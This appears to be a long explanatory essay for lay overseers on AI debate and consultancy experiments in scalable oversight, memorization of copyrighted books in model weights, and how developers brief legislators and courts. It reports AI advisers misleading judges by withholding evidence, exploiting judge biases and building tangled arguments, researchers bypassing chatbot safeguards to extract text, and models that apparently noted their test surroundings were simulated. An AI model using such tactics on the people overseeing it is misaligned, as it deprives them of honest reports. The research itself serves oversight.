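A legislative committee has some advantages over a jury. It can hire someone who knows the subject, whereas lawyers can remove jurors who do. Its members can read whatever they like, call a witness back, send written questions afterwards, and choose their own experts without waiting for either side to offer one.

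Many congressional hearings have no opposing experts, and even trials don't always have them. Cooper and colleagues cite a survey of 529 civil trials in which 86% had expert testimony but only 57% had opposing experts from the same general field. At a hearing with only company witnesses, nobody present may know enough to point out that a test lacked a control group. In civil litigation, a lawyer usually gets the expert's written report well before the trial and often has a paid expert to help her prepare questions. A member of Congress typically gets the witness's statement only a day or two beforehand and has about five minutes for questions, which she may split between several subjects.

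In those five minutes, the easiest things to ask about are the witness's pay, shares and past statements. These are fair questions, but mock juries that heard only such questions were poor at telling the good study from the weak one. A member who wants her colleagues to discount only weak evidence would do better to have a technically trained adviser explain one flaw to her beforehand, and to spend her time making that flaw clear to the committee.

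In the PCB experiment, plain testimony removed the advantage of impressive credentials, presumably because jurors could follow the content and judge it. But the two versions of the testimony contained the same information. A company preparing for a hearing chooses what to include as well as how to word it, so its testimony can be as plain as the 97.6% figure and just as misleading.

Adding a critic to the panel would help if the critic demonstrated specific flaws. If the two witnesses merely contradict each other, Levett and Kovera's results suggest that committee members will trust both of them less. This general scepticism favours whichever side benefits when the committee does nothing, even if the other side has strong evidence. The company benefits if it may release a system unless the legislature acts, and the critic benefits if the company needs approval first.

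## What do experiments with one adviser or two opposed advisers show?

Mock jurors usually hear a fixed script, so they cannot question the expert, and the expert cannot adapt to what they seem to believe. AI researchers have run experiments that allow both, to learn how people could supervise AI systems that know more than they do. In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed having two equally capable systems argue against each other before a human judge, who would decide which was right. The idea works only if lying is harder than refuting a lie. Researchers have since compared such debates with consultancies, in which the judge hears only one adviser. A consultancy is the closest laboratory match to a developer briefing a committee when nobody is there to contradict the developer.

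### How the experiments work

*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) introduced a set-up that later researchers adapted. The advisers read a science-fiction story of about 5,000 words, which the judge never sees. The advisers and the judge then get a question about the story and two possible answers, one of them correct. The researchers chose questions that most people got wrong after 45 seconds with the story but that careful readers all got right. The judge first records how likely each answer seems. These estimates are nearly always close to 50%, because the plot of an obscure story is hard to guess.

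In a debate, each debater has to defend the answer the researchers assign. They write their opening statements simultaneously, then take turns. Each turn can have up to 750 characters, including up to 250 of quotations. Software highlights the genuine quotations, so the judge knows those words are in the story, though a debater can still choose them selectively. After each round the judge can ask questions or comment, then gives a new probability and either stops or accepts a small penalty to hear more. In a consultancy, a lone consultant gets twice the space per turn and has to defend the wrong answer half the time.

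The judge's score is the base-2 logarithm of the probability given to the correct answer, minus 0.05 for each extra round. Before that deduction, a judge who says 90% scores −0.15 if right and −3.32 if wrong, while one who says 50% scores −1 either way. This rewards honesty about doubt, because a judge who is 80% sure can expect −0.72 by saying so but −1.34 by claiming to be 99% sure. Each debater scores the logarithm of the probability the judge gives to that debater's answer, so both try to win.

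### What a lone adviser can hide

The participants were 19 people at New York University, most of them from its debating team. Judges chose the right answer in 84% of 154 debates and 74% of 96 consultancies. When the consultant defended the wrong answer, judges believed it 40% of the time.

Judges in the consultancies did worse than these percentages suggest. Their average score was −1.24, compared with −0.89 in debates, and they would have scored better by answering "50%" at the start and ending the session there. Part of the loss came from the penalty for length, since consultancies averaged four rounds and debates 2.7, but the judges were also overconfident.

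The consultants quoted more of the story per round than the two debaters did together, so an adviser who quoted a lot of genuine evidence was not necessarily honest. Michael and colleagues traced 52% of the wrong verdicts in consultancies to evidence that the judge could not get from a dishonest consultant. In a debate, the opponent could have quoted that evidence. The percentage is based on only about 25 wrong verdicts, but a larger experiment found the same problem.

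The experiment in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) used the language model GPT-4-Turbo for the advisers and 21 people as judges. In 953 verdicts on 47 questions, the judges were wrong in 22% of consultancies and 12% of debates. Hidden evidence contributed to 74% of the errors in consultancies. Judges asked consultants for evidence against the consultants' own answers, but when they got none, they could not tell whether none existed or the consultant was withholding it.

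A legislator faces the same difficulty if she asks the developer of the benefit-claims program whether any other figure would make it look worse. A developer who is hiding the share of frauds caught will say no, just as one with nothing to hide would. Asking still has some value, because it puts the answer on record and makes a later excuse harder. The consultants in the laboratory had no reputation to lose and faced no penalty for concealment.

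A lone adviser was still better than none. In Khan and colleagues' experiment, people were right 60% of the time when they saw only the question and the two answers, and 78% of the time after consulting one adviser. Advisers had to support their claims with quotations that software had checked, and honest advisers usually had better ones.

The researchers also varied how persuasive the advisers were. One model wrote up to 16 versions of an argument, and a second model picked the one most likely to convince the judge. When AI models judged, this selection made verdicts less accurate in consultancies and more accurate in debates. In consultancies, selection helped advisers defending wrong answers more, perhaps because models trained to be honest had more room to improve at misleading people. A company that tests many drafts of its testimony on mock committee members does something similar,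 though its staff may intend only to be clear.

### Early results from debates

In the first experiments with these stories, which Alicia Parrish and colleagues reported in 2022, debates of one or two turns did not significantly improve judges' accuracy. According to Michael and colleagues, the judges could look at the story for 90 seconds and may have learned more by skimming it than from the debaters. The debaters also knew that they would not have to defend a claim for long.

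Michael and colleagues found no benefit from debate when GPT-4 replaced the human advisers. Judges were right in 78% of debates and 80% of consultancies. GPT-4 kept repeating quotations it had already used. It was also bad at misleading judges, who were right in 87% of consultancies when it defended the wrong answer and only 74% when it defended the right one. Current models are far more capable, so this result is a poor guide to how well they could mislead someone.

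In 2024, Zachary Kenton and colleagues extended the research to mathematics, coding and logic, with weaker AI models judging stronger ones. Debate had a smaller advantage over consultancy on these tasks than in the story experiments. Judges that could see everything the debaters saw did little better after a debate than when they answered alone. This suggests that much of the benefit in the story experiments came from debaters revealing text the judge could not see.

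Which result matters more to a lay overseer depends on whether she lacks access to the evidence or the ability to interpret it. Casar and his colleagues could not see OpenAI's logs, much like a judge who has not read the story. A juror with a box of engineering records has the text but cannot interpret it, which is closer to Kenton's experiments. A second adviser who only points to a page may not help her much.

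### A second opinion or a rebuttal?

In a debate, unlike a consultancy, the judge hears a case for each answer, and each debater can attack the other's case. Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, separated the effects of these two differences by adding two kinds of consultancy. They used the same kind of stories, with a small language model for the advisers and a larger one as the judge.

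| Set-up | What the judge considers | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Single consultancy | One adviser's case | 68% |
| Ensembled consultancy | A case for each answer, judged separately, with the two results averaged | 72% |
| Double consultancy | A case for each answer, side by side, by advisers who never see each other's arguments | 75% |
| Debate | A case for each answer, by advisers who can reply to each other | 77% |

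Judges were nine points more accurate with debate than with single consultancy, but seven of those points came without any rebuttal. The other two may not be due to rebuttal either, because the debaters had trained against an opponent and the consultants had not. Judges were also as accurate after one-turn debates, in which nobody could reply, as after two-turn debates.

Training against an opponent changed how the advisers argued. By the end of training, the debaters quoted almost twice as many words from the story as at the start. The consultants seemed to quote less as they became more persuasive, although this trend was barely significant. Nearly all the quotations in their second speech had already appeared in their first.

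*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) also found that rebuttals added little. One AI model proposed a solution to a coding or logic problem, a critic said whether it agreed, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was correct. One independent critique provided most of the benefit, and dropping the later rounds made no measurable difference.

The critic helped in three of five combinations of models. In those three, it raised the judge's score by 7 to 16 points, on a measure that weights recognizing right and wrong solutions equally. It reduced the share of wrong solutions that the judge accepted by 7 to 10 points, while the judge rejected right ones about as often as before. The judge therefore became better at telling right solutions from wrong ones, whereas Levett and Kovera's opposing experts only made mock jurors more sceptical in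 general. One likely reason is that this critic was free to agree, unlike an expert whom one side pays to disagree.

In the other two combinations, the critic was no better than the judge at recognizing wrong solutions. The judge also checked the work much less once a critic joined, and treated the critic's objection as testimony to summarize. Elasky and colleagues suggest that a critic helps only if it can evaluate the answer better than the judge can and the judge checks the critic's claims. Five combinations are too few to establish a rule, but a committee could consider whether both conditions hold before inviting a critic.

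It is too early to conclude that rebuttal is useless, because the judges in both experiments were AI models and Arnesen and colleagues' debaters may have been bad at it. In Michael and colleagues' debates between people, the debaters relied less on quotations than the consultants did, probably because a claim gains credibility when a well-informed opponent does not dispute it. An adviser who expects a reply may also avoid claims that an opponent could refute. A committee that cannot bring a developer and a critic together could still get much of the benefit by asking an independent specialist for a separate written assessment.

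### Listeners who already have an opinion

Unlike judges in the story experiments, legislators often start with an opinion. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) recruited 68 Americans, half with mainstream views on COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones. The participants judged factual claims about the disease, such as whether homemade cloth masks block fewer germs than surgical masks, before and after hearing from AI advisers. Their accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% in debates between two opposed advisers and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% in consultancies with one.

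When a consultant argued for the wrong answer to a judge who had started with the right one, the judge kept the right answer only 49% of the time. People with mainstream views ended up 15 points more accurate after debates than after consultancies. Among sceptics, the gap was about 5 points and could be due to chance.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) used less heated subjects, such as supersonic aircraft, quantum computers and 3D-printed organs. Its five experiments had 507 human participants, of whom 92 judged a straightforward debate and 80 judged a consultancy. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after a debate and fell from 51.3% to 48.8% after a consultancy, though the fall was small enough to be chance.

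One debate concerned American policy on supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s. The United States banned them, but the debater on the wrong side claimed that the government had merely funded research and found the idea unworkable, adding, "You cannot ban something that doesn't functionally exist." The argument sounds logical, and a listener who had never heard of Concorde might well accept it. The other debater replied that Concorde began commercial service in 1976.

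The increase in accuracy calls for some caution because the debate group began well below the 50% that guessing would produce, which left more room to improve, and its final 57.6% is not far above guessing. In groups this small, the gap between the two final scores could easily be due to chance. The changes of mind are better evidence, and the table below shows them separately for people who started with the right answer and people who started with the wrong one. The percentages are calculated from the published results.

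| Experiment | Set-up | Started right, ended wrong | Started wrong, ended right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues, mainstream views | Debate | 13% | 43% |
| | Consultancy | 36% | 42% |
| Carro and colleagues | Debate | 11% | 35% |
| | Consultancy | 44% | 41% |

In both experiments, a consultancy corrected people who were wrong about as often as a debate did, but it misled many more people who were right. A lone adviser moved listeners in whichever direction he argued, while a second, opposing adviser helped those who already had the right answer to keep it. The pattern was the same but weaker among the sceptics in Rahman and colleagues' experiment. So the main benefit of inviting a second witness may be that it helps a committee keep its correct beliefs.

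Consultancies also made people more confident without making them more accurate. In Carro and colleagues' experiment, average confidence rose from 57 to 73 out of 100 after a consultancy, and from 58 to 68 after a debate. Rahman and colleagues measured how well confidence matched accuracy using the Brier score, the average squared gap between the two. Lower scores are better, and debates scored 0.231 while consultancies scored 0.335. Someone who always said "50%" would have scored 0.25, which is better than people did after a consultancy and only slightly worse than they did after a debate.

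Several judges can do better than one. Carro and colleagues grouped people who had seen the same debate into threes and counted their votes, which raised accuracy from 43% before the debate to 63% after it. Giving more weight to confident votes produced 65%. In Khan and colleagues' experiment, combining as many as six verdicts in this way raised accuracy in debates from 88% to at least 95%. But when Carro and colleagues had small groups discuss a debate for a few minutes, accuracy did not change. Discussion did help the mock juries in the PCB trial, but they had more time, and the most successful juries had heard a lawyer explain the flaws in the weaker study. A committee could combine voting and discussion by having members write down their verdicts before they talk.

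### Weak judges and smaller questions

An overseer could give the judging to another AI model, but when Carro and colleagues tested several, the results were mixed. GPT-5.2 improved from 85% to 90% after reading debates, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85% to 79%, though that fall could be chance. Panels of copies of one model tended to follow their majority, even when the minority was right. Panels of different models did better when they talked. So an AI judge may help, but copies of the same model don't provide independent opinions.

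Another approach makes the judge's task easier. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, let two AI advisers who start with different answers change their minds. In each round, the advisers identify the crux, the premise or step their disagreement depends on, and examine the evidence for it. Each then keeps its answer or adopts the other's. If they still disagree at the end, the judge has only the crux to decide. On expert-level questions, weaker models were right 62.1% of the time when judging these exchanges, compared with 49.2% when judging ordinary debates.

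The improvement depends on how often the advisers agree on the right answer. Suppose they do so in 50% of disputes, agree on the wrong answer in 15%, and stay divided in 35%. If the judge accepts any answer they agree on and picks the right side 55% of the time when they are divided, her accuracy is 50% + 0.35 × 55%, or about 69%. In an ordinary debate the advisers never agree, so her accuracy would be 55%.

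That calculation assumes both advisers want the right answer. If the adviser who is wrong never gave way, and the honest one gave way in 15% of disputes, the judge's accuracy would be 0.85 × 55%, or about 47%, which is worse than with a debate. Jiang and colleagues did not test their method against deliberate dishonesty, and acknowledge that a dishonest adviser could undermine either method.

Australian courts ask opposing experts to write joint statements, which are a human version of this method. In the dispute over Anthropic's incidents, for example, the company and an outside researcher might agree that the models wrote that their surroundings were simulated, and disagree only about whether the models acted on that belief. The two sides might then agree that re-running the test with clear signs of a real network would help settle this. A legislator could follow the result of that test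 much more easily than an argument about whether the models were "misaligned". However, the experts could agree on a point and both be wrong, particularly if both depend on the industry for work.

### How debates go wrong

An honest debater can lose by failing to make the best argument. This happened in 46% of the debates that Michael and colleagues' judges got wrong. Among the debates that Khan and colleagues' judges got wrong, the honest side used evidence poorly in 67%. The story often contained a passage that would have settled the question, but the debater did not quote it. At a hearing, a committee may similarly take the critic's failure to answer a claim as a sign that the claim is true, when the critic did not think of the answer in time.

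Honest debaters sometimes said false things too. In Michael and colleagues' debates, falsehoods that the honest side was caught telling contributed to 8% of the wrong verdicts, and at least one honest debater had lied because they thought it would help. Judges usually turned against anyone they caught in an obvious lie. A critic who exaggerates a real danger takes the same risk, because if the developer disproves the exaggeration, the committee may conclude that there is no danger.

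Judges also made the mistake of stopping too early. In a third of the debates they judged incorrectly, they stopped after the first round or immediately after changing their minds, before anyone could respond to their latest reasoning. Michael and colleagues suggest requiring at least one more round in both situations. A committee chair could similarly let each witness respond to the members' provisional conclusion.

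A dishonest debater may also make an argument too tangled to refute. Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano encountered this in 2020, when they ran debates on physics puzzles. A debater would build an argument with many steps whose conclusion both sides knew was wrong, but neither could confidently say which step contained the mistake. Suppose an argument for a system's safety has 20 steps, each independently 97% likely to be true. The chance that all 20 are true is about 54%, but a critic who challenges any one step can say only that it has a 3% chance of being wrong, which sounds like quibbling.

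Michael and colleagues saw little of this in their debates, perhaps because a short quotation could often answer a question about a story. Arguments about how a language model will behave in untried situations have more steps and less text to check them against. It is better for a judge who cannot follow such an argument to say she is unsure than to pick a side, but people do not always recognize when they should be unsure. Even in debates, judges who said they were at least 95% sure were right only 88% of the time.

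Advisers can also learn to exploit a particular judge's biases. In 29% of the debates that judges got wrong in Michael and colleagues' experiment, the dishonest debater had appealed to a judge's false intuition. Arnesen and colleagues tested for this kind of exploitation by showing their advisers' arguments to a second AI judge that was not used in training. Debaters who did well with the original judge also did well with the new one, with a correlation of 0.98. The correlation for consultants was only 0.51, which suggests that they had partly learned tricks specific to the original judge. An opponent seems to make such tricks less useful, but does not eliminate them. In 2026, L. Wells and colleagues trained debaters with a weak AI judge and found that the debaters' proposed answers to mathematics problems became more accurate even as they learned to exploit the judge.

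A company preparing a witness can study a committee's members in much the same way, by reading their speeches and past questions. A campaign group can do the same, and may know which members already fear the technology.

### From the laboratory to a hearing

All these experiments give the two advisers equal access to the material they argue about. At a hearing, the company has the logs, the test results and the model, while the critic may have only what the company has published. The equivalent in the story experiments would be to let one debater read the story and show the other only the passages the first chose to quote. The second debater could point out contradictions but couldn't quote a passage the first had left out, and missing evidence was the main cause of error in consultancies. Adding a critic without access would therefore probably help much less than the experiments suggest.

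In the experiments, one of the two answers is also guaranteed to be right, so a judge who is certain that one debater is wrong can conclude that the other is right. A committee can't reason that way, because both witnesses may be wrong. The developer of the benefit-claims program and its critic both gave true figures that would have misled the committee, in opposite directions. A member who realized that the developer's figures were misleading and adopted the critic's view would still have been wrong. Choosing a position midway between the two would not be safe either, because the truth need not lie there.

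When Khan and colleagues removed the checked quotations in tests with AI judges, accuracy fell because debaters arguing for the wrong answer could lie more easily. Judges who saw only quotations, without any arguments, did best. The researchers warn that without verified evidence, a debater could invent a different story in which the wrong answer was right. Of the human judges who answered a survey, 81% said they relied mostly on the quotations.

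Committees could copy this part of the experiments more easily than the others. A company that will not publish its logs could still let a few outsiders read them in confidence. A critic among them could look for passages the company had left out, and a neutral specialist could check that each side's quotations appear in the logs. Committee members would still have to decide what the quotations meant.

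The rates of deception do not carry over to real briefings. Researchers made consultants defend the wrong answer half the time, and nobody knows how often developers do so. If developers defended a false conclusion in one briefing in ten, and listeners believed 40% of those, 4% of all briefings would mislead them. But the 40% comes from judges who knew that each consultant had an even chance of defending the wrong answer, and who learned the right answer after each session. A legislator who expects witnesses to be honest, and may wait years to find out whether one was, could be easier to deceive.

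## Is it accurate to say that an AI model learns from books as a reader does?

AI companies often compare training a model to reading, while many of their critics compare the finished model to a compressed file such as a JPEG. Judges and officials in several countries have relied on one analogy or the other in copyright disputes. Most simplifications that lay overseers hear are hard to check, but researchers have been able to test what these two analogies predict because Meta and some other developers publish their models' weights.

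*Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (Lemley and Cooper, 2026) reports that more than a hundred pending lawsuits claim that generative AI infringes copyright. Most concern the copying companies do to train a model. A separate question is whether the trained model still contains the books. If it does, anyone who downloads the model may be making another illegal copy, and a court could order the model destroyed.

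### What the companies said

The U.S. Copyright Office asked for comments on AI in 2023, and its *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 3* (2025) quotes the companies' filings. Google wrote that there was "no copy of the training data" in the model. OpenAI called the opposite view "a common and unfortunate misperception of the technology" and described the weights as "large strings of numbers" that reflect statistical relationships. The Atlantic's *AI's Memorization Crisis* (2026) quotes a plainer sentence from OpenAI's letter: "models do not store copies of the information that they learn from."

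In a footnote to a later filing in the same inquiry, OpenAI acknowledged that models can "on rare occasions" memorize training data and output an excerpt word for word. It called this a bug that developers try to prevent. Meta cited a study in which one model had memorized about 1% of its training data. An official who read the main statements but not the footnotes would not have known that "no copies" was not quite right.

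The companies' public explanations rely more on analogy. OpenAI's web page *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed*, updated in April 2025, compares ChatGPT to a teacher who has studied for a long time and can explain ideas without reproducing the original materials. OpenAI's *Approach to data and AI* describes its models as "learning machines, not databases". According to The Atlantic, Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, has defended the technology's "right to learn" from books "like a human can".

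The way training works does not imply that a model retains only the gist of a book, or that a developer who has bought a book can train on it without the author's permission. A listener who accepts the comparison is likely to assume both, because readers usually forget a book's wording and don't need permission to read a book they have bought.

### How a text can end up in the weights

During training, each passage shifts the model's weights slightly. These shifts usually mix with those from millions of other passages, and the model ends up with general patterns, for example that "The dog barked at the" is more likely to continue with "cat" than with "moon". But training can also encode a particular text in the weights strongly enough that it can be reproduced, which is called memorization. If a passage occurs many times in the training data, the small shifts can add up until each next piece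 of the passage is nearly certain. Software that runs the model will then reproduce the passage.

The linguist Noam Chomsky's sentence "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" shows the difference. He invented it as an example of a grammatical sentence that makes no sense, so general knowledge of ideas or sleep would hardly help anyone guess it. The U.S. Copyright Office recounts that when researchers gave Meta's Llama 3 the word "Colorless", the model assigned a 20% probability to "green" and more than 90% to each word after that.

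To reproduce a long passage, a model must give each correct piece an even higher probability. If it gives every correct piece a 90% chance, the chance of getting 50 in a row is only 0.5%. At 99% per piece, it is about 60%. A model that often reproduces a page exactly must give nearly every correct piece a probability close to 100%, and if the page is distinctive, the only plausible explanation is that the text is in the weights.

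Models are more likely to memorize text that is repeated in their training data, and larger models generally memorize more. Beyond that, nobody can reliably predict which texts a model will memorize. Lemley and Cooper stress that the people who build the models typically don't know either, so companies are not hiding the answer. Google and OpenAI may therefore have believed what they told the Copyright Office, although researchers had been extracting training text from language models since at least 2021.

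### What researchers found in the weights

Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, tested 14 models on 200 books from Books3, a collection of nearly 200,000 pirated e-books that Meta and others had used for training. They took overlapping passages from throughout each book, gave the model the first half of each passage, and calculated the probability that it would produce the second half exactly. Each half was 50 tokens long, or roughly 40 words.

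The table compares the first *Harry Potter* novel with *Sandman Slim*, a fantasy novel by Richard Kadrey, who was suing Meta. All three models had trained on both books.

| Model | Book | Share of the book reproducible with a probability of at least 1% | At least 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B (Meta) | *Harry Potter* | 90.9% | 43.3% |
| | *Sandman Slim* | 0.4% | 0.1% |
| Llama 1 65B (Meta) | *Harry Potter* | 25.5% | 4.4% |
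| | *Sandman Slim* | 0.3% | 0.1% |
| Pythia 12B (open research model) | *Harry Potter* | 0.4% | 0.1% |
| | *Sandman Slim* | 0.3% | 0.3% |

These percentages are for short passages, and the model was given the correct preceding text each time. The researchers also gave Llama 3.1 70B only the first few words of *Harry Potter*, and it generated the entire book with a 99.2% match. Most of the differences were in formatting or between British and American spelling. When they gave the same model the opening sentences of *Sandman Slim*, it wrote a different story. But it named the hero, James Stark, who was not in those sentences, so it had retained something of the book, much as a reader might.

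Cooper and colleagues checked that they weren't counting lucky guesses by running the same test on text the models could not have memorized. When they tested Llama on four books published after its training ended, they found only copyright notices and popular quotations. When they tested Phi 4, a Microsoft model that had not trained on whole copyrighted books, one book yielded only famous passages that are common online, such as verses from the King James Bible.

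Llama 3.1 70B had memorized only about 0.6% of random passages from Books3, but practically all of George Orwell's *1984*. The companies' claim that memorization is rare can therefore be true on average and still mislead a judge who has to decide about one book. The benefit-claims developer's 97.6% figure could mislead in the same way, because it averaged over cases that the committee needed to see separately.

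The study can't show how many books a model has memorized in total. It covered one book in a thousand from the collection, and the researchers picked half of them by hand, including many popular titles. Even the Llama model that had memorized the most text had barely memorized most of the 200 books. But the test counted only exact matches, so it probably missed some memorized text. It also used models that simply continue a text, without the restrictions that companies put on their chatbots.

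In *Extracting books from production language models* (2026), Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues tested commercial products that do have such restrictions. In August and September 2025, they recovered 95.8% of the first *Harry Potter* book from Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 76.8% from Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, 70.3% from xAI's Grok 3 and 4.0% from OpenAI's GPT-4.1. They had to bypass the safeguards on the Anthropic and OpenAI models, but not on the other two.

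These figures can't be used to rank the companies because each comes from a single run, with different settings for each model. GPT-4.1 refused to continue after the first chapter, so its 4.0% measures only what the product output, and its weights could contain more of the book. The researchers mainly chose books they already knew Llama had memorized. Even so, most of their experiments with eleven copyrighted books recovered 10% of the text or less. All four models are now old, and newer ones could reproduce more or less text.

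### How officials and judges reasoned

The U.S. Copyright Office rejected the comparison with human learning in its 2025 report, pointing out that a student who wants to learn from every book in a library still has to buy or borrow them and isn't allowed to copy them all. This is a good answer to the argument that training must be legal because reading is. The Office also contrasted the "imperfect impressions" that people retain with the "perfect copies" made in training. That comparison is misleading, because the perfect copies are the files a company feeds into the training software. The weights are the counterpart of a person's memory, and they hold very little of the wording of most books.

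The Office was more careful about the weights themselves, concluding that copying them infringes copyright only if the model has memorized a substantial part of a protected work. It explained how numbers can contain a picture using the example of the JPEG format, which stores an image as coefficients for a set of waves. Nobody can see the picture by looking at the coefficients, but a computer can use them to display it.

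Two federal judges in California ruled on training in June 2025, and both found for the companies on that point. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, Judge William Alsup dismissed the authors' fear of competition from AI writing by comparing training to teaching schoolchildren to write well. In *Kadrey v. Meta*, Judge Vince Chhabria thought this was a poor analogy because one person with a language model can quickly produce countless competing works. Both judges were considering the effect on the market for books. The speed and scale of a model's output, which a schoolchild can't match, matter far more to that question than whether the model stores text.

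Memorization played little part in either ruling. According to The Atlantic, Alsup accepted that Claude had memorized significant portions of books, but the authors had not included this in their complaint. Chhabria cited expert evidence that Llama could reproduce no more than 50 tokens (pieces of text) from the plaintiffs' books.

That evidence gives the right impression for *Sandman Slim*, but not for the work of another plaintiff, Ta-Nehisi Coates. Cooper and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 70B had memorized most of his *We Were Eight Years in Power*. The Atlantic adds that the model produced more than 10,000 words of "The Case for Reparations", an essay reprinted in that book, when given the essay's first sentence. The expert may well have been honest, because a less sensitive test, or a test of a different version of Llama, would find less. But "no more than 50 tokens" sounds like a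 fact about the model alone, when it also depends on the test. A judge has no easy way to notice this if the other side's experts haven't found more.

In November 2025, courts in Munich and London reached opposite results on whether a model itself can be a copy. GEMA, a German music-licensing organization, showed that ChatGPT could output close imitations of song lyrics. The Munich court compared the model to MP3 and JPEG files and ruled that it contained copies of the lyrics. The decision was still under appeal when Lemley and Cooper published their article in 2026. The London court ruled in *Getty Images v. Stability AI* that the image generator Stable Diffusion was not a copy of Getty's photographs.

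The rulings don't necessarily conflict, since the models, the works and the laws all differed. But the English judgment's statement that the weights "do not directly store the pixel values" of the training images shows how a true technical description can mislead. A JPEG doesn't directly store pixel values either. It stores wave coefficients, yet a JPEG of a photograph is still a copy. Whether Stable Diffusion contains a particular photograph depends on whether the model can reproduce it, and the statement about pixels doesn't settle that.

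### Is compression a better analogy?

The Atlantic argues that "lossy compression" describes AI models more accurately than learning does. A lossy format such as JPEG or MP3 saves space by discarding some detail, so the result only approximates the original. The analogy does explain how a list of numbers can contain a recognizable work. Some people in the industry have used it too. In 2022 Emad Mostaque, then chief executive of Stability AI, boasted that his company had compressed 100,000 gigabytes of images into a two-gigabyte file that could "re-create any of those". Artists who sued the company later quoted a similar boast in their complaint.

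The boast was wrong by Mostaque's own numbers. He cited two billion images and a file of two to four gigabytes, which leaves one or two bytes per image. Two bytes can distinguish only 65,536 possibilities, far too few to identify one of two billion images, let alone reproduce it.

Defenders of the industry have used similar arithmetic to argue that the model cannot contain its training images, but the arithmetic shows only that it cannot contain all of them. A thousand images compressed to 100 kilobytes each would take up only 2.5% of a four-gigabyte file, so the model could still contain some. One researcher showed The Atlantic that Stable Diffusion had produced near-exact copies of several dozen training images.

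Computer scientists also use "compression" in a precise sense that is easy to confuse with the everyday one. A model that predicts text well can help store a book in less space, because a computer needs to record only where the book differs from the model's predictions. To recover the book, the computer needs both the model and that record. For *Harry Potter* and Llama 3.1 70B, the record would be almost empty. For *Sandman Slim*, it would be long, and the computer could not recover the book without it. A JPEG contains everything needed to display its picture, so a judge who thinks of JPEGs won't expect this difference between books.

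The two analogies can be compared by asking what a listener would expect Llama 3.1 70B to write after the opening of each novel.

| Description | *Harry Potter* | *Sandman Slim* | Whom the errors favour |
|---|---|---|---|
| It learned from the books as a reader does | A loose imitation | A loose imitation | Developers, for the few books that are memorized |
| It stores the books as a JPEG stores a picture | The book, with some errors | The book, with some errors | Mostly authors, for the many books that are not memorized |
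| What it wrote | The book, nearly word for word | A different story with the same hero | |

The reader analogy fits most books but is badly wrong about a few. Those few matter more than their number suggests if they tend to be famous books, which people quote and copy most often online. The analogy also misses that a model's memory is copied each time someone downloads the model, while a person who knows a novel by heart has the only copy of that memory. Users downloaded one version of Meta's Llama 3 more than six million times in a month.

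The writer Ted Chiang called ChatGPT a "blurry JPEG" of the web. This analogy is nearly right about *Harry Potter* but wrong about most of the books tested. The error benefits authors whose books the model has not memorized, as well as lawyers who want to represent all authors in a single class action, which is easier if the model treats every book alike. The analogy can also favour developers in one respect, because someone who takes the blur literally will not expect the model to reproduce a whole chapter exactly.

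Some of the critics' other phrases have the same weakness. The Atlantic calls a language model "essentially a huge database" of contexts and likely next tokens, and Cooper and colleagues report that authors who sue often portray models as giant copying machines. Anyone who believed these descriptions would wrongly expect to find *Sandman Slim* in Llama. Cooper and colleagues criticize both sides for oversimplifying, and their results support that criticism.

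### Keeping the words, checking the details

Lemley and Cooper argue that "storage", "memory" and "compression" each reveal something about AI models but also mislead. "Storage" wrongly suggests separate files that someone could point to. "Memorization" suggests a student preparing for an exam, and they regret that the research literature settled on the word. They would still keep these terms because each also has an exact technical meaning. They think it is a mistake to conclude that a model stores nothing just because it is unlike a ZIP file.

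Lemley and Cooper make the same objection to a more elaborate analogy. Some researchers compare recovering a text from a model to reconstructing a picture from a brain scan, where a second program has to turn the signals into an image. The comparison implies that the person doing the test supplies much of the result. Lemley and Cooper reply that the model itself produces the text, without a second program, and that a properly checked test can rule out the prompt as the source.

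Lemley, a law professor at Stanford, discloses that he has represented the defendants in some of these cases, including *Kadrey v. Meta* and *Bartz v. Anthropic*, though he had no clients as of July 2026. Cooper, a computer scientist at Yale, had earlier argued that a model can be a copy of what it has memorized. Their joint experiments produced evidence that hurts Lemley's former clients, which is some reassurance about bias. Others can also repeat the work on open models, whose weights are published.

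A more accurate description than either analogy would be: "For most of the books tested, the model keeps roughly what a casual reader might, but for a few it keeps almost every word, and only testing can show which books those are." A judge reading this would see that a result for one book or model is weak evidence about another.

Lemley and Cooper expect American courts to decide that a model contains a copy of a work only if extracting it is straightforward, although they find that result unsatisfying as policy. By that standard, Llama 3.1 70B probably contains *Harry Potter* but not *Sandman Slim*. Claude 3.7 Sonnet would be a harder case, because the researchers recovered nearly all of *Harry Potter* but had to defeat the product's safeguards first. Neither analogy would help a judge decide whether that counts as straightforward.

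## What happened when developers described their systems to legislators, regulators and courts?

Legislators, regulators and judges can seldom check a developer's account of its system directly, the way anyone with a powerful enough computer can test how much of a novel Llama has memorized. When they have discovered an important omission, it has usually been through an accident, a leak or a lawsuit.

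The fullest recent record concerns Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet. Its cars carry passengers with nobody in the driver's seat, but the driving software can send a question to a remote worker, who looks at the camera images and answers. In February 2026, a senator asked how much these workers do.

### Waymo's phone-a-friend

Waymo made the best-known comparison in a May 2024 blog post, which likened the arrangement to "phone-a-friend", the quiz-show lifeline that lets a contestant call someone for advice. Tangermann quotes the post in *It Turns Out That When Waymos Are Stumped, They Get Intervention*.

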